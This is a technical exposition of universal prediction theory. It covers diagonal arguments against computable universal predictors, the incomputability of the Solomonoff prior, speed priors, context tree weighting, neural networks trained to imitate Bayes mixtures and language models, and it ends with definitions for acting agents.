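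No predictor can meet both demands. Take any computable predictor $P$ and build a sequence as follows:

1. Run $P$ before any symbol has appeared. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. Run $P$ on the symbols written so far and choose the next symbol by the same rule.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

These steps form a program, so the sequence is computable. $P$ never gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability above one half. If $P$ guesses the more probable symbol, and guesses 0 in a tie, it is wrong at every step, while the informed predictor is never wrong.

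The resulting sequence can be very simple, as it is for Laplace's rule of succession. The rule initially gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the program writes 1. The probability of 1 then rises to 2/3, so the program writes 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The program keeps alternating in this way, producing the sequence 101010...

The program can still make $P$ predict badly in two harder cases. First, the program may only be able to approximate $P$'s probabilities, though to any desired precision, so it cannot always tell whether a probability is exactly one half. But it can choose symbols to which $P$ gives a probability below, say, 0.51. Second, $P$ may guess at random. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the program can then write the symbol that $P$ is less likely to guess, so $P$ does no better than a coin toss.

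The program for the sequence consists of the program for $P$ and a few extra instructions, so if the program for $P$ is 1,000 bits long, the program for the sequence is at most 1,000 bits plus a constant. By the earlier bound for deterministic sources, the Solomonoff prior makes at most about that many errors on the sequence, while $P$ makes errors forever.

Carnap replied that the demand to learn every computable pattern was too strong. Putnam's example was a law that makes exactly the prime-numbered positions red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. A computable predictor can learn all such laws, so his reply avoids the contradiction by giving up universality.

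Putnam blamed Carnap's approach, because scientists seem to meet both demands in another way. They propose hypotheses over time and predict from the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, who builds on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that this method depends on where the proposals come from. No program can list all computable sequences and nothing else, because one could use the list to compute a sequence that differs from the first in its first symbol, from the second in its second symbol, and so on, and this sequence would not be on the list. A computable source of proposals therefore misses some computable sequence. If the proposals come from outside the method and need not be computable, Carnap's methods could use them too.

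The same obstacle explains why Solomonoff's class contains semimeasures. A program can list all programs, but it cannot determine which of them will print forever, so a class that a program can list has to include those that stop printing.

### A lower bound on time

Suppose a predictor takes at most $T(n)$ steps to make its prediction after $n$ symbols, where $T$ never decreases. The program that contradicts it runs the predictor once for each symbol it writes, so its first $n$ symbols take at most about $n\,T(n)$ steps, apart from some bookkeeping. For example, a predictor that takes $n^2$ steps per prediction mispredicts every symbol of some sequence whose first $n$ symbols can be computed in about $n^3$ steps or fewer.

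For faster-growing running times, the extra factor of $n$ disappears. If the predictor takes $2^n$ steps to guess the next symbol after seeing $n$ symbols, the predictions needed for the first $n$ symbols take $1+2+4+\dots+2^{n-1}=2^n-1$ steps, so computing the sequence up to that point takes no more steps than the predictor's next guess.

A predictor that learns every sequence whose first $n$ symbols can be computed in at most $t(n)$ steps must therefore sometimes take more than roughly $t(n)/n$ steps to make a prediction.

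Legg describes a predictor that learns a whole class of this kind. After $n$ symbols, it runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. It discards the programs whose output contradicts the data or is too short, and predicts the next symbol of the first remaining program in a fixed order. Suppose some program prints the sequence and, from some point on, finishes the $n$-th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps. Once $n$ is large enough, the predictor runs this program. Every program ahead of it in the order either prints the same sequence or at some point contradicts the data, so the predictor eventually stops making errors.

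The predictor is short but slow. It runs about $2^{n+1}$ programs for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, or $4^{n+1}$ steps in total. At a billion steps per second, predicting the next symbol takes more than an hour after 20 symbols and about 150 million years after 40. A better search might take fewer steps, but by the lower bound no predictor for the same class can stay below roughly $2^n/n$ steps.

Legg notes that $2^n$ could be replaced by a faster-growing computable function, such as $2^{2^n}$. For any such time limit, there is a short program that learns every sequence computable within it, but any such program fails on some sequence that takes longer to compute.

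### A lower bound on memory

A predictor with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number $S$ of internal states. If it is deterministic, its current state determines its guess, and that state and the symbol it then sees determine its next state. Suppose the symbol is always the opposite of the guess. Each state then determines the next one, so within $S$ steps the predictor returns to a state it has already been in, and from there the states and symbols repeat. The sequence on which every guess is wrong is therefore eventually periodic, with a period of at most $S$.

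For example, a predictor with $S=4$ states can store the last two symbols and predict that the older one will come next, as if the sequence had period two. Its states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the older symbol written first, and it starts in state 00.

| Step | State | Guess | Actual symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
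| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 00 |

The predictor returns to its starting state after four steps. It is wrong at every step on the sequence 1100 1100 1100..., which has period four.

Other predictors with four states fail on shorter patterns. One of them keeps a score from 0 to 3, which goes up by one after each 1 and down by one after each 0, within those limits. It guesses 1 if the score is 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. If the score starts at 0 and the sequence is a 1 followed by the two-bit pattern 10 repeated forever, the score alternates between 1 and 2 after the first bit, and every guess is wrong.

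Counting states gives a much stronger bound if we ask only that the errors never stop. Once a predictor has stopped making errors, its state determines the rest of the sequence, because each correct guess is also the next symbol. Two sequences with different futures must leave it in different states. There are $2^p$ sequences that repeat a block of $p$ symbols from the start, so a predictor that eventually stops making errors on all of them needs at least $2^p$ states, or $p$ bits of memory. A predictor that stores the last $p$ symbols meets this bound exactly.

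The four-state predictor in the table can therefore learn all sequences with a block length of two, but no four-state predictor can learn all sequences with a block length of three. The table's predictor is wrong two times out of three on 001 repeated. A predictor with 20 bits of memory has about a million states. It is always wrong on some sequence with a period of at most about a million, by the diagonal argument, and it also fails to learn some repeating block of only 21 symbols, by the counting argument.

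Thus no fixed amount of memory is enough to learn every periodic sequence, but a short program can learn them all if its memory can grow. Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) describes a program that stores everything it has seen. It tries each combination of an initial stretch and a repeating block, in a fixed order, and predicts from the first that fits the stored data. This program learns every eventually periodic sequence, so the sequence that contradicts its predictions cannot be periodic.

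### Why the Solomonoff prior escapes

The Solomonoff prior $M$ escapes the argument because the second program cannot run it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves that $M$ is not computable by assuming the opposite. If $M$ were computable, so would be the sequence $z$ that contradicts it:

$$z_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } M(1\mid z_{<t})>\tfrac12,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

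$M$ gives each symbol of this sequence a conditional probability of at most one half, so it gives the first $t$ symbols a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But a computable $z$ would be one of the candidates, with some positive weight $w$. As a deterministic source, it gives its own first $t$ symbols a probability of one, so dominance would require

$$2^{-t}\ge M(z_{1:t})\ge w>0\quad\text{for every } t.$$

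This is false once $t$ is large enough. For example, if the program for $z$ had 5,000 bits, its weight would be $2^{-5000}$, and the contradiction would appear at symbol 5,001.

The proof assumes only that $w$ is positive, so it applies to every reference machine, every choice of positive weights and the normalised prior. The Solomonoff prior is incomputable because its class contains every computable sequence, and favoring simple hypotheses in a different way would not make it computable. Leike uses a similar argument to show that AIXI, an agent that extends Solomonoff's predictor to choosing actions, is also incomputable.

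### How incomputable is it?

Some incomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) determine how hard it is to approximate several versions of Solomonoff's prior. A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it. The guesses may go up and down, and the program need not show how close they are.

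| Quantity | Can a program approach it from below? | Can a program converge to it at all? |
|---|---|---|
| $M(x)$, the probability of a string | yes | yes |
| $M(a\mid x)$, the forecast of the next symbol | no | yes |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$, both strings and forecasts | no | yes |
| $M$ without the programs that stop printing | no | no, for some reference machines |

A program can approach $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a minimal program $p$ has printed $x$. A forecast is a ratio of two such values, so its approximation can go down as well as up, but it still converges because $M(x)$ is never zero.

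Sterkenburg shows that no other method can approach the forecasts from below, using a proof close to Putnam's original argument. If one could, a program could write zeros until it confirmed that $M$ gives another 0 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because $M$ converges on every computable sequence, including one that continues with zeros forever. The program would then write a 1 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence would be computable, but $M$ would give a probability below one half to each of its infinitely many ones, which contradicts that convergence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adopts this proof as simpler and more elegant than Leike's earlier one with Hutter.

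A program also cannot approach the forecasts from above. The forecast of a string $x$ before any symbols have been seen is its probability $M(x)$, so a program that could do this could approach $M(x)$ from both sides and compute it, which is impossible.

The last row of the table concerns the prior obtained by removing the programs that eventually stop printing and dividing by a constant to get a proper probability distribution. Identifying these programs requires knowing, after each symbol a program prints, whether it will ever print another. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which no program can produce approximations that converge to this prior. Normalising $M$ step by step avoids this problem.

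These levels affect the claim that $M$ is the best possible forecaster. Sterkenburg considers a defense of this claim against the earlier objection that a mixture over all computable predictors is not a possible method. On this defense, if every member of Solomonoff's class counts as a possible method, then $M$ does too, and the bound on log loss would make it a universal learning machine.

He rejects this defense because forecasters use conditional probabilities, and those of $M$ are only limit computable. Anyone who accepts $M$ as a possible method should therefore accept every limit computable forecaster. But for each of these, Putnam's construction gives a limit computable sequence on which the forecaster never converges. The same happens at every higher level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks incomputable problems by difficulty. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right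 and that no universal learning machine exists. The bound on log loss still holds, so $M$ is at most a constant worse than any computable forecaster, but it isn't the best among forecasters that are as hard to compute as it is.

### What an approximation without an error bar is worth

A program that converges to $M$'s forecasts is an *anytime algorithm*, meaning that the user can stop it at any point and get a provisional answer. If the program has run long enough, the answer is close to $M$'s forecast, but the user does not know how long that is.

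The answer can change drastically and without warning after a long period of stability. Suppose the only program found so far that prints the data has 40 bits and continues with a 0, so the provisional probability of a 0 is close to one. After $10^{15}$ steps, a 30-bit program finishes printing the same data followed by a 1. It has 1,024 times the weight of the first program, so the probability of a 1 jumps to about 0.999.

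A user can calculate an error bar for a forecast from the total probability of the undecided programs, those that have neither printed the data nor contradicted it. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 0.003 to the probability of the data followed by a 0, and 0.001 to that of the data followed by a 1. Normalising these gives a forecast of 0.75 for a 0. If the undecided programs have a total probability of 0.02, the true value could lie anywhere between 0.125 and 0.958. The error bar may never become small, because some undecided programs will run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them.

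No computable stopping rule can solve this problem. For example, running the approximation for $2^n$ steps after $n$ symbols gives a computable predictor. The diagonal argument then gives a sequence, computable in about $2^n$ steps, on which this predictor is always wrong. A longer schedule includes slower programs and so can detect more patterns, but the same argument applies to it.

Leike and Hutter require any ideal predictor or agent to be at least limit computable, since otherwise an ordinary computer could not even approximate it. This is a sensible minimum, and $M$ meets it. But limit computability guarantees only that the computed forecasts for a given string will eventually approach the ideal value, and a forecaster must give a probability before the next symbol arrives. Practical approximations therefore restrict the candidate class or penalize slow programs, as speed priors do.

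### Why strong predictors must be complex

$M$ has a very short definition. Legg shows that a computable predictor cannot be equally simple, even if it only has to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. In his terms, a predictor learns a sequence if its errors eventually stop, however much time and data it needs.

His theorem states that any predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of at most $n$ bits must have a complexity of at least $n$ bits, up to a constant. The diagonal argument yields a sequence that the predictor does not learn and whose complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. Since the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits, this sequence must have a complexity of more than $n$ bits, so the predictor's complexity can fall below $n$ bits by at most a constant.

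This is nearly the best possible bound, because a predictor of about $n+2\log_2 n$ bits is enough. It stores the number $h$ of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. Before each prediction, it runs all these programs of at most $n$ bits until $h$ of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts from the first that fits the data. Programs that stop printing eventually drop out, leaving only those that print forever. For $n=1{,}000$, storing $h$ takes about 1,021 bits. No single program can compute $h$ for every $n$, because it would give a computable universal predictor, which is impossible.

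Even under this theorem, simple predictors can learn some complex sequences. The rule of always guessing 0 learns any sequence that ends in zeros, however complicated its beginning, and Legg's program for periodic sequences learns any sequence that repeats a random block, however long the block is. But he also proves that there are sequences no short predictor can learn. Suppose a predictor always copies whichever predictor of fewer than $n$ bits has made the fewest errors so far, and each bit of a sequence is the opposite of what it predicts. The current leader is then wrong at every step. Since there are only finitely many predictors of fewer than $n$ bits, all of them keep making errors forever.

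Any such sequence must also be extremely slow to compute, because the short predictor described earlier learns to predict every sequence that takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. Legg's result therefore matters less in practice than it may seem to. A short program can predict the sequences that a real computer could produce at any length, but its running time is the obstacle.

Legg also shows that mathematical proof cannot identify very strong predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express such claims, there is a number $m$ beyond which the system cannot prove, of any predictor, that it learns all sequences up to $n$ bits. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one for a given $n$, and then output the predictor that the proof was about. This program would need only enough bits to describe the formal system and the number $n$, which takes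 roughly $\log_2 n$ bits. The predictor would then have a much shorter description than the theorem allows. (The argument assumes that the system proves only true claims of this kind.)

Legg estimates that $m$ would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, though he does not derive the figure. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, so the limit would apply to predictors of modest generality. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This conclusion holds for predictors that have to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Proof is still possible when the sequences must be computable within a time limit, as Legg's proof for the $2^n$ predictor shows.

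Universal predictors are therefore incomputable, not just inefficient. No program computes the forecasts of $M$ to a known accuracy, even with unlimited time and memory, so $M$ has no running time to reduce. Legg's $2^n$ predictor is inefficient in the ordinary sense, since it has a definite running time that a faster computer or a better algorithm could reduce. A predictor can be computable only if it fails to predict some computable sequences.

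## How much of the guarantee survives a limit on computation?

A computable predictor can keep much of the universal guarantee if it covers fewer sources. A predictor whose prior penalizes slow programs makes at most logarithmically many errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time, but it is far too slow for practical use. Context tree weighting is a fast and exact Bayes mixture, but it can only learn patterns that depend on a fixed number of recent symbols. A neural network trained to imitate a mixture can match it closely on average but still predict much worse on a rare source.

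### Penalizing slow programs

The Solomonoff prior gives a program the same weight whether it prints the data in a second or in a billion years. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a prior that also depends on running time. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* defines it through an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. The prior is

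$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-|p|},$$

where the inner sum runs over the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before and has half the weight.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that this is equal, up to a constant factor, to the sum of $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. They also introduced a second speed prior, which simply divides each program's Solomonoff weight by its running time:

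$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

In an earlier example, a 30-bit program finished after $10^{15}$ steps and reversed a forecast based on a 40-bit program, because the shorter program had 1,024 times the weight. If the 40-bit program takes 1,000 steps, $S_{Kt}$ gives the 30-bit program only about a billionth of the 40-bit program's weight, so the forecast hardly changes.

The guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ covers sources that are *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that a program can compute $\mu(x)$, up to a constant factor, in time polynomial in the length of $x$. $S_{Kt}$ dominates these sources in a weaker sense. It gives each string at least a certain fraction of its probability under the source, but the fraction shrinks as the string grows. Filan and colleagues show that it shrinks slowly enough for the earlier loss bound to hold, except that the relative entropy $D_n$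 may now grow with the logarithm of $n$, whereas for the Solomonoff prior it stays below a constant.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a deterministic source. If a program $p$ prints the first $n$ symbols in $t(n)$ steps, $S_{Kt}$ gives them a probability of at least $2^{-|p|}/t(n)$. By the earlier halving argument, a predictor based on it makes at most $|p|+\log_2 t(n)$ errors. For a 20-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, this bound is 46 errors in 10,000 symbols and 59 in a million, compared with 20 for the Solomonoff prior on a sequence of any length. The bound rises gradually for slower programs. If the 20-bit program takes $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, the bound is 120 errors in 10,000 symbols, and it becomes useless only when the running time grows exponentially.

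For a random source, the constants depend on the source, and the theorem does not specify them. If the fraction for the 0.7 coin of weight $2^{-20}$ were $2^{-20}/n^3$, the bound on extra errors in 10,000 tosses would be 789, compared with 436 for the Solomonoff prior. The average excess per toss would still tend to zero.

Some growth in total log loss is unavoidable. No program can print $n$ symbols in fewer than $n$ steps, so $S_{Kt}$ gives every string of length $n$ a probability of at most $1/n$. Its total loss is therefore at least about 20 bits after a million symbols, even if all of them are zeros. Part of this loss comes from probability that disappears as programs run longer, and normalization could restore that probability. Filan and colleagues leave open whether their loss bounds can be improved.

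Schmidhuber's original prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, has a weaker guarantee. It also makes at most logarithmically many errors on a deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time, but the proof fails for random sources because this prior counts program length twice. Most sequences of $n$ fair coin tosses have no program much shorter than $n$ bits. Each has probability $2^{-n}$ under the coin but roughly $2^{-2n}$ under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, so the relative entropy grows in proportion to $n$ and the loss bound becomes trivial. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable bound holds, though a trivial bound does not prove that the forecasts are bad.

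*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* treats this bias against randomness as a prediction about physics. If the speed prior governs our universe, apparent noise such as the timing of neutron decay should come from a short, fast pseudorandom generator. A prior over programs is a substantive assumption here, and someone who believes in genuine chance has a reason to prefer $S_{Kt}$.

### What the speed priors cost

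Both priors can be computed to any chosen relative accuracy by running the first $k$ phases of FAST and adding up the contributions found. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, all later contributions total at most $2^{-k}$. For $S_{Kt}$, Filan and colleagues prove only a bound of $2/(k+1)$, because there are very many long programs and some might finish soon after reading their input. Guaranteeing a remainder of at most one thousandth takes 10 phases for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, or about 18,000 steps. For $S_{Kt}$, it takes 1,999 phases and more than $10^{605}$ steps with this method.

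These have a known error, unlike the approximations to the Solomonoff prior. But the error must be small compared with the probability of the string, which can be exponentially small, and this requirement leads to the running times in the table.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence computable in polynomial time | at most logarithmic | at most logarithmic |
| Extra errors on a random source estimable in polynomial time | no useful bound known | at most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ |
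| Time sufficient for any string of length $n$ | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time sufficient along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

Each prior learns every sequence computable in polynomial time, so by the diagonal argument neither can run in polynomial time on all strings. The polynomial entry in the table applies only to sequences that are easy to compute, so it does not conflict with this.

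By the known upper bounds, the prior with the better guarantee therefore takes longer to compute. Filan and colleagues compare this prior, $S_{Kt}$, with Vovk's 1989 predictor, which fixes in advance a polynomial limit on the time needed to compute a source's probabilities. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time but can miss sources that need a higher polynomial. $S_{Kt}$ covers all polynomials at once but takes longer to run. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) instead cuts off the sum over programs, using a fixed-length speed prior. This version is finitely computable but is not guaranteed to converge to the full one.

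Bayes optimality relative to the predictor's prior survives in all these cases, but the constant limit on total error does not. A logarithmic limit implies that the average squared error per step tends to zero, but not that the error at each step does.

### Averaging over context trees

*Context tree weighting*, which Willems and colleagues published in 1995, restricts the class of sources instead of penalizing programs. Its candidates are *tree sources*, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a variable number of the most recent symbols. In an example from *A Parallel Two-Pass MDL Context Tree Algorithm for Universal Source Coding* (2014), a 1 follows a 0 with probability 0.03 and follows 11 with probability 0.98. If the last two symbols are 01, the probability of a 1 also depends on the symbol before them, and is 0.95 after 001 and 0.97 after 101. The four contexts 0, 11,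 001 and 101 are the leaves of a binary tree of depth three.

The predictor is given neither the tree nor the probabilities at its leaves. There are 26 possible trees of depth at most 3, 458,330 of depth at most 5, and more than $10^{181}$ of depth at most 10. Context tree weighting computes the exact average over all trees of depth at most $D$ while updating only $D+1$ nodes per symbol.

Each node stands for a context $s$ and stores how many zeros, $a$, and ones, $b$, have followed it. The *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator* gives a further 1 the probability $(b+\frac12)/(a+b+1)$. Let $K_s$ be the product of the probabilities that this rule gave to all the symbols seen after $s$. At the maximum depth, the node's weighted probability $P_s$ is simply $K_s$. At every other node it is

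$$P_s=\tfrac12K_s+\tfrac12P_{0s}P_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that extend $s$ one symbol further into the past. The first term treats $s$ as a leaf, and the second splits it. Multiplying out the products from the root downward gives one term for every possible tree, so the value at the root is a Bayes mixture over all trees, even though the algorithm never lists them.

With a maximum depth of one, there are only two trees. One is a single coin, and the other is a pair of coins, one used after a 0 and the other after a 1. Suppose the data are 1010 and the symbol before them is a 0. Forecasting the next symbol requires the probabilities of 1010 and 10101.

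| Node | Zeros and ones so far | Probability so far | Probability if a 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 0 | 0 and 2 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| Context 1 | 2 and 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Root as a single coin | 2 and 2 | 3/128 | 3/256 |
| Root, weighted over both trees | | 21/256 | 33/512 |

The forecast probability of a 1 is the ratio of the last two entries, 11/14, or about 0.79. The single coin would give 0.5 and the pair of coins 0.83. After four symbols, the weight of the pair has risen from 1/2 to 6/7. The last symbol was a 0, so the update changes only the root and the node for context 0.

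*Context Tree Switching* (2011) states a redundancy bound for the method, where *redundancy* is the number of extra bits in a compressed file compared with the ideal for the source. Without the two bits that the bound allows for turning probabilities into a code, the excess log loss on a sequence from a tree source with a set of leaves $S$ is at most

$$\Gamma_D(S)+|S|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{|S|}+1\right)$$

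bits, if $n$ is at least $|S|$. Here $\Gamma_D(S)$ is the cost of describing the tree, one bit for each node above the maximum depth. The rest is the cost of learning a probability at each leaf. Larger trees have smaller weights, so the method has its own version of Occam's razor.

With a maximum depth of three, the tree with four leaves adds 5 bits, and its leaves add 26.6 bits over 10,000 symbols. The total is 31.6 bits, or about 0.003 bits per symbol. Raising the maximum depth to ten adds only two bits. No other method can do much better on all such sources. *A Universal Parallel Two-Pass MDL Context Tree Compression Algorithm* (2014) cites a theorem by Weinberger and colleagues that any code needs nearly $\frac12\log_2 n$ extra bits per unknown parameter, except on sequences whose total probability approaches zero. For four parameters and 10,000 symbols, that term is also 26.6 bits. According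 to *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011), the per-symbol redundancy of context tree weighting approaches this kind of lower bound as the sequence grows.

Relative to tree sources, then, almost nothing is missing. The method is an exact Bayes mixture, its regret is close to the best possible, and its total running time is proportional to $nD$. The logarithmic growth is the price of unknown real-valued probabilities, not of the limit on computation. (The Solomonoff prior has a constant limit for this source, but only because a short program can specify numbers such as 0.03.)

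Outside the class, the method can fail on very simple patterns. For example, a short program can generate a repeating block of 2,048 bits in which every string of eleven bits occurs exactly once. In such a sequence, each context of up to ten symbols precedes a 0 and a 1 equally often. The forecasts of context tree weighting with a maximum depth of ten therefore approach one half and stay there, while the Solomonoff prior makes only a few errors before it predicts the pattern correctly. Carnap accepted this restriction in his reply to Putnam.

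### Training a network to imitate the mixture

Both methods above calculate a prior from its definition. A third method trains a neural network on many sequences drawn from a mixture. The mixture's own forecasts have the lowest expected log loss on such sequences, so training to minimize this loss pushes the network toward them. Most of the computation happens during training, and each forecast afterward takes comparatively little. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* to interpret large language models as performing approximate Bayesian inference within their context.

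Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied the idea to the Solomonoff prior. They generated random programs for a small universal machine, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output. They prove that the observed frequencies converge to a truncated version of the prior, which limits program length, running time and output length, and that this version converges to the full prior as the limits grow. They also prove that, under mild conditions similar to Sterkenburg's, one can favor some programs over others without losing universality. When they did so, the yield of interesting programs rose by a factor of 137.

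These theorems are about the data. Applying them to a trained network requires assuming that the network can represent the prior and that training finds it, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic. Also, no computable schedule for raising the limits guarantees that the truncated prior is close to the full one.

In the experiments, each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five types of network in three sizes, including Transformers, the type behind most language models, and LSTMs, which carry a fixed-size memory from symbol to symbol. They trained each network for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, then tested it on 6,000 sequences of the training length and on others four times as long.

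The clearest result comes from networks trained on binary tree sources, where context tree weighting provides the exact optimum. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer matched the total regret of context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. A network did reproduce a Bayes mixture here, but a simple algorithm can already compute that mixture.

No such optimum is available for the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper limit on the loss, based on the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence. An ideal mixture would automatically meet this limit, since the generating program is one of the terms in its sum. All the networks beat the limit, which is a sign of real learning but doesn't show how far they were from the ideal.

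Transfer to other tasks was modest. Transformers trained on program output showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, while LSTMs transferred best to tree sources. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed to generalize, even on tree sources, and the LSTMs did better. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* attributes this failure to how the Transformers encoded positions. That may be right, but the universal guarantee covers sequences of unlimited length, so a test at the training length leaves out much of what makes the guarantee valuable.

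### What a small training error can hide

Even a network that is nearly perfect in training can lose the guarantee for particular sources. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng consider a predictor whose expected total log loss on sequences from the mixture exceeds the mixture's own by at most $\eta$ bits. For each source in the class, they prove that the expected total squared error is at most

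$$\frac{e\ln2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The first term is the familiar one with a slightly larger constant. The second term is new and divides the training error by the weight of the source. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and the weight is $2^{-20}$, the limit is about 1,172, compared with 13.86 for the exact mixture.

For example, suppose the network copies the mixture everywhere except after one particular beginning, to which the mixture gives probability $2^{-20}$. For 1,048 symbols along one continuation of that beginning, the network gives each of the two possible symbols probability 1/2. This adds less than 0.001 bits to the training loss, because the beginning almost never occurs in training. But on a deterministic source that produces that beginning and continuation, the squared errors at those steps add up to 524. Li and Teng prove that for the universal mixture,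 penalties of order $\eta/w_\mu$ are possible on infinitely many sources, so no better analysis can remove the second term.

The average looks very different. If sources come up as often as their weights imply, the same network's expected excess over the mixture is at most $\eta\ln2$, or 0.0007. A benchmark that averages over many common tasks can therefore show excellent results while the guarantee for a rare source is nearly worthless. (Li and Teng used AI tools to draft their proofs and report that they checked and revised all of them.)

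The theorem also suggests a remedy for families of sources that matter but seldom occur, which is to include them deliberately in the training data. If 1% of the training sequences come from such a family and the training error is again 0.001 bits, the average excess on that family, relative to a mixture over the family alone, is at most 5.8. This bound holds for the family's average, not for each member. Someone must also know in advance which family matters, and a universal predictor was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

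A network trained on a finite set may give probability zero to an event missing from that set, which makes its expected log loss infinite. Li and Teng show that squared error avoids this problem, and that its sampling term falls exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. Their result assumes that training and test sequences have the same length, and they list longer test sequences as an open problem.

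### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models train on human text instead of the output of random programs, so the argument from sampling does not directly connect them to the Solomonoff prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) nevertheless defends the connection. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports Wan and Mei's finding that fine-tuning improved models more when it used examples on which they had performed poorly. This is weak evidence for Solomonoff induction in particular. It fits a Bayesian account, in which surprising data cause the largest updates, but almost any method that trains on log loss makes larger corrections where the loss is higher.

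*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects outright the identification of large language models with Solomonoff induction. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) treats Solomonoff induction as a useful conceptual starting point, but points out that there is no general mathematical equivalence between it and Transformers, and that the convergence theorem does not automatically extend to them.

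Compression experiments give a more direct test, because a good imitation of a universal mixture should adapt to unfamiliar kinds of data. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images or audio, and on combinations of these. A single model could compress several kinds of data well if it had trained on them. Unlike large foundation models, these small models generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen.

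The small models thus behave more like mixtures over their training data than like universal predictors. Large models transfer better, which is consistent with a broader mixture but may also be because their training data contain much more. Either way, a network with fixed weights and a bounded amount of computation per symbol is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence on which every one of its guesses is wrong.

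## What changes when the learner must also act?

A learner that acts influences both what it observes and what it can still achieve, while a predictor's guesses do not affect the sequence. A universal mixture still predicts well when the learner acts, but good predictions no longer guarantee small losses, for two reasons. The learner sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that another action is better. A single wrong action can also lower every later reward, whereas a wrong guess adds only one error.

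### Environments, policies and value

At each step $t$, an *agent* chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a *reward* $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts before step $t$ form the *history* $h_{<t}$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that chooses an action after each history, possibly at random. An *environment* $\nu$ gives each possible percept a probability that depends on the history and the latest action. Multiplying these probabilities gives

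$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k),$$

the probability of the percepts if the agent takes these actions. The double bar is a reminder that the environment assigns no probability to the actions.

In the model, the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike considers this accurate for a chess program, but often not for a machine in the real world, which is part of its environment.

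The agent's goal is a high total reward. Since an infinite sum of rewards may diverge, *discounting* gives the reward at step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t$, and the weights have a finite sum. With $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ on, the *value* of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

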